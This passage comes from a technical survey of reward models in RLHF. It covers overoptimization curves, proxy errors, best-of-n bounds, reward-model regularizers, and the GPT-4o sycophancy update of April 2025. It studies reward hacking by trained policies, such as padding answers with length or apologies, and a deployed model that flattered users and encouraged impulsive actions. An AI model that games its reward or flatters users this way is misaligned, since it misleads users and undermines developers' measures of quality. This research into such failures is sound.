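| C overscored by 1.5 | 1.253, 0.405, 1.5 | 1 of 3 | 0.230 | 1.426 | 100% |

The third reward ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is perfect, but it can still cause a large loss because a policy can mix responses. It gives the same expected score, 1.574, to a policy that always answers B and to one that answers A 86% of the time and C 14% of the time, although the gold reward is 0.405 for the first policy and 1.075 for the second.

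STARC, however, can't detect the doubling in the second row, while calibration can. Ignoring the doubling is correct for a policy that simply maximizes its expected reward, but not for one trained with a KL penalty. With the penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so at β = 1 the share of A in the best policy rises from 42% to 68%.

In simulations with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The distance is harder to estimate in larger tasks. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.897, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, with the negated reward farthest away at 1.706. A language model has far more possible responses than these tasks have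 states. The regret bound also covers every possible policy, including policies that training with a KL penalty would not reach.

### Predicting the change in gold reward

If the policy stays near the reference policy, a narrower question may be enough: how will the gold reward change when training uses this proxy at this β? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact answer for the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalized objective. That policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a weight,

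w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)],

where r is the reward used in training and E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The change in expected gold reward is then the covariance between the gold reward and this weight:

E_new[gold] − E_ref[gold] = Cov_ref(gold, w).

To prove this, we write the new policy's expected gold reward as the reference policy's average of the gold reward times w. Since w averages 1 under the reference policy, subtracting that policy's expected gold reward leaves the covariance between the gold reward and w. The right-hand side depends only on the reference policy's responses, so the prediction needs no training.

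At β = 1, the weights of A, B and C under the faithful scores are 2.121, 0.909 and 0.606. If the proxy scores C 1.5 too high, the weights become 1.032, 0.442 and 1.322.

| | Reference policy | Trained on the correct reward | Trained with C overscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.2 | 0.424 | 0.206 |
| Probability of B | 0.3 | 0.273 | 0.133 |
| Probability of C | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.661 |
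| Expected gold reward | 0.372 | 0.642 | 0.312 |

The covariance is 0.270 when training on the correct reward and −0.060 when training on the proxy, so training on this proxy makes the policy worse than no training. When training is light (large β), the covariance is approximately Cov_ref(gold, proxy)/β, so the sign of Cov_ref(gold, proxy) shows whether light training helps or hurts. If the proxy is correct, Cov_ref(gold, proxy) is the variance of the reward.

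A second formula isolates the cost of the proxy's errors. Let N(y) be the proxy score minus the gold score, let w now be the weight under the gold reward, and let E_gold be the average under the policy trained on the gold reward. The gold reward lost by training on the proxy is

Cov_ref(gold, w · (1 − exp(N/β) / E_gold[exp(N/β)])).

If the error is the same for every response, the fraction equals 1 and the loss is 0. In the example, N is 0 for A and B and 1.5 for C, so exp(N/β) is 1 for A and B and 4.48 for C, with an average of 2.055. Compared with training on the correct reward, the error more than doubles the probability of C and roughly halves those of A and B. The formula gives a loss of 0.330, the difference between 0.642 and 0.312.

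This loss can't exceed the range of the gold scores. In the example it is 0.154 at β = 2, 0.330 at β = 1, 0.668 at β = 0.5 and 1.212 at β = 0.1, close to its limit of 1.253. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β, but that is true of the factor exp(N/β), not of the loss.

The experiments in the same study covered summarization and safety, and tested the prediction only for policies scored by the reward they were trained on. Estimates usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 sampled responses per prompt, though more slowly for small β. Best-of-n came close to the predicted optimum, while PPO and two other common training methods fell well short at every KL divergence tested. The identity may therefore predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using it to choose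 between reward models before training, but they didn't test this.

### Why a low test error can hide a large loss

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object to judging a reward by its error on test data, because that error covers only the responses in the test set, and a policy trained on the reward may produce quite different ones.

Suppose the reference policy also gives a fourth answer, D, once in 1,000 responses. D is as bad as C, with a gold score of 0, but the proxy scores it 10. All the other scores are correct. On the reference policy's responses, the average error is 0.01, and the proxy misranks fewer than 0.4% of the pairs of different answers. But at β = 1, the error multiplies D's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000. The trained policy answers D 93% of the time, and its expected gold reward is 0.045, compared with 0.642 for a policy trained on the correct reward.

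More generally, an error of about β · log(1/p) is enough to offset the rarity of a response with probability p. This threshold is 6.9 for D at β = 1, and it falls in proportion to β.

In theory, a low test error does limit the loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, if all scores are bounded, the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. But the constant can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 10 and β = 1, that is about 485 million, so the bound would be useful only if the error were extremely small.

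The covariance identity is exact, but estimating the covariance from samples has the same difficulty. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of not containing D, and the estimate would then show no problem.

### How well benchmark scores predict training results

For best-of-n, the reference policy doesn't change, and reward models' benchmark scores predict the results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven existing benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those seven. Many of the questions, such as those in mathematics and programming, have known answers, so this is weak evidence about matters of taste.

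The same study trained a policy with PPO against 17 reward models and found that, above a moderate level, a reward model's benchmark score predicted little about how well the trained policy performed. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same average, as long as they suited the policy and the training prompts. That average was close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained directly on the preference data without a reward model.

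*R-Align* compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Training a policy against either model steadily raised the policy's reward. But on independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, RRM-32B reached 59.0% of its correct verdicts for the wrong reason, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts it reached for the wrong reason to 46.9%.

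*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that, among reward models of different sizes, a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a better result on the chat benchmark ArenaHard. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses. Response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. A static set of pairs can easily miss such a weakness, because the responses that exploit it appear only once a policy starts optimizing against the reward model.

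Preferences that vary from person to person are even harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with their rankings after best-of-n and after PPO. The rank correlation was 0.257 for best-of-n and 0.371 for PPO. Two earlier datasets for personalized preferences had correlations between 0.029 and 0.143.

### Using another model as the gold standard

Many results on reward models depend on a gold reward that is itself a model, such as ArmoRM in the experiments of Razin and colleagues and of Shang and colleagues. Such experiments can't reveal an error that the gold model shares with the proxy.

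Suppose that the gold model in the example also overscores C by 1.5. The reference policy then has an expected gold reward of 1.122, and the policy trained on the proxy has 1.304. Researchers would report an improvement of 0.182, although the policy got worse by 0.060 according to people's judgments. Shared errors are plausible because reward models often learn from similar data and start from related language models. Like the proxy, the gold model also has to score responses that change as the policy is trained, and its scores become less certain as those responses move away from the kind of text it learned from.

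Shang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a second gold model and with a GPT model as judge, and found similar trends. Their result is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of ArmoRM, though all three judges could still share a bias, such as scoring longer answers higher.

The measure of reasoning quality in *R-Align*, which predicted training results well, has a related weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also judged whether other models' explanations matched them. It had the lowest rate of wrongly reasoned verdicts of any model tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, as one would expect when a model is compared with its own explanations. The experimenters checked Gemini's judgments against human annotators' judgments, a step that experiments with a simulated gold reward often omit because of the cost.

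## When optimizing a learned reward starts to lower quality

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of overoptimization, using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of different sizes, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

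### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence directly, as log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold reward over the initial policy then followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

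For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain is 1.79. The gain falls more gently past the peak than it does for best-of-n. When each method is at twice its own peak distance, reinforcement learning has lost 39% of its best gain and best-of-n has lost all of it.

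Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold near that point. Both formulas also fall without limit as d grows, which is impossible if gold rewards have a minimum. The formulas describe the range that the experiments covered.

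### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew. With α = 1, a small drop in β, from 0.4 to 0.3, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

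More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or training data.

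Policy size made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

KL divergence is useful for tracking optimization within one method, but it can't show which of two methods has optimized more. Under best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n, while under PPO without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, which increases KL without any optimization, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding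 little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. In their PPO runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

### Why independent noise causes a shortfall but no decline

The simplest account of the gap is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise. Suppose that, across the responses to a prompt, the gold reward X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 0. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is then

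E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope of the best linear prediction of X from the proxy, which equals their covariance, Var(X), divided by the proxy's variance. If X has variance 1 and Z has variance 0.5, the fraction is 2/3, so a response selected for its score of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2 and an expected noise of 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Still, the slope is positive at every score, so the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy.

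Training with a KL penalty gives the same result without assuming normal distributions. Let λ be 1 divided by the price of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by a weight proportional to exp(λ(X + Z)), which is exp(λX) times exp(λZ). The first factor shifts the gold reward and the second shifts only the noise, so the two remain independent. The policy's expected gold reward is exactly what it would have been at the same λ without noise. The noise inflates the proxy score and uses up KL divergence, but it does no other harm. (The argument fails if extreme errors are so common that exp(λZ) has an infinite average.)

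The expected gold reward can therefore decline only if the proxy's errors depend on the response. As λ rises, the policy shifts probability toward responses whose proxy score exceeds its current average, and the expected gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of gold and proxy under the current policy. The peak comes where this covariance reaches zero. Past the peak, the covariance is negative, so higher proxy scores tend to go with lower gold rewards among the policy's responses. A proxy that ranks all responses to a prompt correctly can't cause this, because two quantities that always rise together can't have a negative covariance.

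A shortage of data doesn't have to cause a decline either. The proofs in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* use a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward, given the comparisons seen so far. Under any policy, the expected proxy reward then equals the expected gold reward, so raising one raises the other. This proxy gives unfamiliar responses moderate scores, whereas an ordinary reward model can give them extreme scores, and optimization then makes the overrated ones more likely.

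Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers too long for that to hold. They had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Gao and colleagues think that most of the β term comes from such failures outside the training data, and that noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy from the start.

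### Decline under best-of-n

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the proxy scores, so we can replace each score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses. The selected response's percentile has density n · u^(n−1). As n grows, this density concentrates near u = 1, so the selected response's gold reward eventually depends only on the gold reward of the responses with the highest proxy scores.

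Even a very small share of bad responses can be enough for optimization to lower quality. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the bad answer D only once in 1,000 responses, but the proxy scores D highest.

| Samples (n) | Chance of returning D | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.372 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.877 |
| 22 | 2.2% | 1.220 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.134 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.461 |
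| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.008 |

Khalaf and colleagues worked out when such a decline happens. At large n, the gold reward falls if it decreases as the proxy score increases at the very top of the proxy's range, and keeps improving if it still increases there. Their conditions allow steady improvement, steady decline, or a fall followed by a rise, as well as a rise followed by a fall. They nonetheless call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods.

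The expected gold reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, although the theorem states that it has at most one for any bounded gold reward. For example, if the gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it turns twice. The theorem's claim holds if the gold reward rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases. Khalaf and colleagues choose n by using a sample of gold scores to find where the slope is zero, so if there are several turning points, their search could settle on the wrong one.

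Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bounded how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n.

Here ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. C measures how rare the better policy's responses are under the reference policy. If the better policy always gives one answer, and the reference policy gives it 20% of the time, C is 5. As the number of samples grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one.

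The sum is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the error to an eighth quadruples the optimal number of samples and reduces the bound to a quarter. Huang and colleagues proved that a better selection method can reduce the bound to an eighth for the same cut in error. They also constructed cases in which the loss grows as ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. These worst cases show that quality can decline even when the average error is small, but not that it will decline with a given reward model.

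The decline also appears in tests that don't rely on a gold model. Huang and colleagues used a public reward model to select answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known solutions. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, even though the selected answers' proxy scores kept rising.

### Larger models and more data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested how the peak depends on data. It trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, theory limits the gain to

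σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), explains why early gains grow in proportion to d. The second says how much the data can support. At p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The KL divergence worth spending grows like log M, so doubling the data justifies about 0.69 more.

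The highest gold gains closely followed √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. Log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, though it clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels had no noise. All of these tests selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy without training a new policy.

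In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge model picked one, and training made that story more likely relative to the other. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold model had 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes, and agreed with 79% of held-out votes.

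At every size, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that answered directly. Yet policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating (on a chess-style scale) in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the one trained with the direct judge peaked at 961. Larger direct judges continued to help even when they were bigger than the policy.

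The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using another model as the standard, with inconclusive results. Their experiment does establish that overoptimization persists with reward models much larger than most of those in the 2022 study, and that higher accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee a higher peak.

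### Retraining the reward model

If a proxy fails on responses unlike its training data, developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and train it again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, and that α and β stay the same. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum over all rounds is

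d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining thus adds βd log k. Under the formula, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high, which can't continue indefinitely as k grows. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down once the rounds became short enough.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained under every method. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample.

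Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most reliable approach. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula assumes, but it did worst. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, its responses became less varied, and its average gold reward didn't exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula assumes short rounds, but Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each, long enough to pass the peak. A better reward model couldn't easily repair a policy that had already overoptimized.

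### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related failure in a deployed product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term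 feedback.

A small change in the reward weights can cause such a shift. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.1 higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and further training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of test users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch the model. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward measured.

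OpenAI published no curves of proxy and gold reward, so the episode doesn't show where any peak lay, or whether less training on the same rewards would have avoided the problem. OpenAI attributes the problem mainly to a change in what the reward favoured. Experiments also support the mechanism. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, cites Shapira and colleagues (2026), who give a formula for how RLHF amplifies sycophancy and confirm the predicted direction under best-of-n.

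### When faster optimization lowers the peak

If faster training takes the policy through the same stages in fewer steps, the gold reward peaks earlier but at the same height, so a developer who stops at the peak loses no quality. Scaling up all the scores has nearly this effect, because it leaves best-of-n unchanged and otherwise acts like a weaker KL penalty.

Regularizing a reward model can change the peak quality reached during optimization if it changes the relative scores of responses. Under best-of-n, it must change their order. With a KL penalty, changing the relative gaps between scores is enough if the reward model already ranks some responses wrongly. If regularization widens an overrated response's lead, the policy moves toward that response sooner and gains less from the reward model's correct judgments, which lowers the peak. It could instead widen the lead of good responses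 and raise the peak.

It is hard to tell from early progress which of these has happened. Under best-of-n, a learned reward with α = 1.1 and β = 0.3 gives a higher gold reward than one with α = 1 and β = 0.2 until d = 1, where the two are equal. Its gold reward then peaks at 1.01, while the other's peaks at 1.25. The fast early gains from high-variance proxies in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiments faded similarly.

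When quality peaks earlier in training, developers are more likely to miss the peak, even if it is just as high. The proxy reward rises both before and after the peak, so they need fresh human judgments or another independent test to notice that quality has started to fall. If they test every 200 steps, they will have several policies close to the best one when the peak is at step 2,000, but a peak at step 100 may pass before the first test. They can go back to an earlier version if they saved one. If they continue from the overoptimized policy, the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest that later rounds may not recover the lost quality.

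## Regularizers applied while the reward model is trained

Optimization lowers quality when a reward model overrates particular responses, so developers often try to prevent such errors while training it. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry loss, or change the labels or the network, hoping the scores will generalize better. Some of these regularizers fix the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and some shrink the margins between scores. Others restrict the features the network uses to compute a score, or remove the influence of one feature, such as length.

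### Centering the scores

A simple regularizer penalizes the sum of a pair's scores:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

If a prompt has only one pair, the penalty shifts both scores equally until they add up to zero. A and B then score 0.424 and −0.424, and their margin is still 0.847. If people compared A, B and C with one another equally often, the three pairwise sums can all be zero only if all three scores are zero. The penalty then shrinks the margins as well as centering the scores, but at λ = 0.01 it shrinks them by only about 3.5%.

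Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead penalizes the square of the average score over a training batch. The penalty's gradient is the same for every score in the batch, so it pushes them all up or down together and can affect margins only indirectly, through the parameters that different responses share. Hong and colleagues attribute the method's restraint of extreme scores to a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient would suit a penalty on the squares of individual scores, but it doesn't follow from their formula.

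Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with and without the regularizer, on 51,200 comparisons, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. They tested them on new prompts, on responses from four language models absent from the training data, and on both together. The reward models generalized less well to unfamiliar language models than to unfamiliar prompts. On new prompts, the rank correlation between an ordinary reward model and the gold reward fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The regularized reward models agreed best with the gold reward in every test. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against a regularized reward model, its gold reward kept rising, but with an ordinary reward model it stalled halfway through training.

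Another experiment tested 8-billion-parameter reward models on the RM-Bench benchmark. The longer, better-formatted response is the worse one in the benchmark's hard pairs and the better one in its easy pairs.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
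| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it nearly as much on the others, which suggests that the reward model relied less on appearance without becoming more accurate overall. This may still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs predicts a trained policy's performance best and accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it at all. With λ = 0.001, the trained policy's responses were 39% shorter than with the ordinary reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses with a correction for length, rose from 8.41% to 9.02%.

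### Shrinking the margins

Label smoothing treats each human choice as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing rate ε, the loss for a pair with margin m is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

At ε = 0.1, the best margin for a 70 to 30 split is the one that would normally represent a 66 to 34 split. If people compared A with B and B with C, the scores of A, B and C become 0.986, 0.323 and 0 instead of 1.253, 0.405 and 0. Penalizing the squares of a pair's two scores has a similar effect. The next table shows the margin each method gives a single pair, with a weight of 0.1 on the squared scores.

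| People who prefer the first response | Faithful margin | Label smoothing | Squared-score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.59 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.20 | 1.63 |

Both methods keep margins finite when all the labels agree, which is their main attraction. But they shrink strong preferences much more than weak ones. Label smoothing cuts the margin for a 60 to 40 split by a fifth and the margin for a 99 to 1 split by more than half.

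Uniform shrinkage would do less damage. Halving every margin gives A, B and C scores of 0.626, 0.203 and 0. The order stays the same, but the scores now imply that people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 instead of 70 to 30. Since E[r/2] − β · KL is half of E[r] − 2β · KL, halving the margins has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. At β = 1, that policy's share of A falls from 42% to 30%. Reward variance falls to a quarter, from 0.225 to 0.056, which raises the minimum training time in Razin and colleagues' bound by 59%. A developer who knows about the shrinkage can restore the original policy by halving β, but no choice of β can undo label smoothing, because label smoothing changes the margins by different proportions.

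Shrinkage can make a reward more faithful when there is too little data to show how divided people are, because the unregularized margins are often too large in that case. It doesn't correct careless labels. Suppose people prefer one response by 75 to 25 but pick the wrong one by accident a tenth of the time. The labels will split 70 to 30, and label smoothing at ε = 0.1 will move the model's prediction to 66 to 34, further from the true split.

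Some losses go further and discard most information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. A hinge loss stops decreasing once the margin between the two scores reaches a fixed size, and for a single pair the best margin is that size whether people split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. Hong and colleagues found that it occasionally beat ordinary training on responses from unfamiliar models. They also tried dividing each margin by the combined size of the two scores, which prevents the model from predicting any preference stronger than about 80 to 20. That version did worse than ordinary training in every test.

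*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a term with the opposite aim. While the policy trains, the reward model keeps learning from the policy's responses, and an added loss spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt. The loss uses standardized scores, so it can only change their relative spacing. It is lowest when one response stands out and all the others tie. For A, B and C, this would push B's score down to C's and erase the 60 to 40 preference between them. The pairs used in this stage are the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so no human judgment corrects the change.

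### Constraining the features

Learning to rank responses can damage what the underlying language model already knew about text. To prevent this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They keep the original language output next to the new score output and train both together:

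loss = (1 − α) · (Bradley-Terry loss) + α · (text-generation loss).

In the simplest version, the second term rewards the network for giving a high probability to the text of the chosen response. This term doesn't contain the scores, so with enough comparisons the scores of A, B and C can still reach their faithful values. GRM mainly affects responses that the comparisons don't cover, such as the rare answer D in the earlier example, and the loss doesn't determine whether those responses' scores rise or fall. Yang, Ding and colleagues derived the term from the problem of training a reward model against a policy that exploits it. Their derivation ties the policy to the scores, but the practical method doesn't, so the derivation motivates GRM without guaranteeing that it works.

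*InfoRM* (2024) limits how much the network can record about a response at all. The network turns each response into a list of numbers with random noise added, and computes the score from that list. Training minimizes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β · (KL for chosen + KL for rejected),

where each KL term measures how far the distribution of those numbers is from a fixed normal distribution. (This β is again unrelated to the KL penalty on the policy.) The network has to pay for every feature it records, so a feature is worth recording only if it helps enough to predict people's choices. This is an information bottleneck.

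The penalty is meant to drop irrelevant features, but it can also remove weak preferences. Suppose B and C differ in a feature that affects no other comparison, and a share p of people prefer B. By a standard inequality in information theory, recording the feature improves the prediction by at most (2p − 1)² times the information recorded. The penalty therefore outweighs the improvement if β exceeds (2p − 1)², which is 0.04 for a 60 to 40 split and 0.16 for 70 to 30. At β = 0.1, A would still score above B, but B and C would tie. A bottleneck thus erases near ties first, unlike label smoothing, which weakens near-unanimous preferences most.

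Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) combined a similar charge with a more restricted score in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their model describes each response by a list of factors θ, none of them negative, and multiplies each factor by a weight in a shared list Φ, also non-negative:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Two KL terms, one for θ and one for Φ, favour lists with most entries close to zero. A factor can only add to a score, so a bad response scores low because few factors are active. A, B and C can still score 1.253, 0.405 and 0, with no active factors for C. The weight on the KL terms was 0.00001, and a penalty that small would remove only preferences very close to a tie.

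The next table compares these methods using Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, trained on either 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. Each cell gives accuracy for the smaller training set, then the larger. The last two columns use data from other sources. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

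| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 / 72.1 | 70.3 / 73.4 | 69.1 / 71.2 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 / 71.5 | 68.8 / 72.1 | 71.9 / 71.2 |
| GRM | 71.5 / 73.2 | 78.7 / 79.8 | 73.0 / 73.4 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 / 76.2 | 83.9 / 85.4 | 71.4 / 74.6 |
| Bayesian non-negative model | 74.2 / 77.0 | 83.6 / 86.4 | 75.2 / 76.1 |

All three feature-based methods beat ordinary training, with the largest gains on HHH-Alignment. Label smoothing made little consistent difference to accuracy, but accuracy is the wrong test for label smoothing, which mainly changes the sizes of margins. Duan and colleagues report the same figures as Yang, Ding and colleagues for the first three rows, so they probably reused them. Small differences between the older and newer methods may therefore come from the training set-up.

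### Results after policy training

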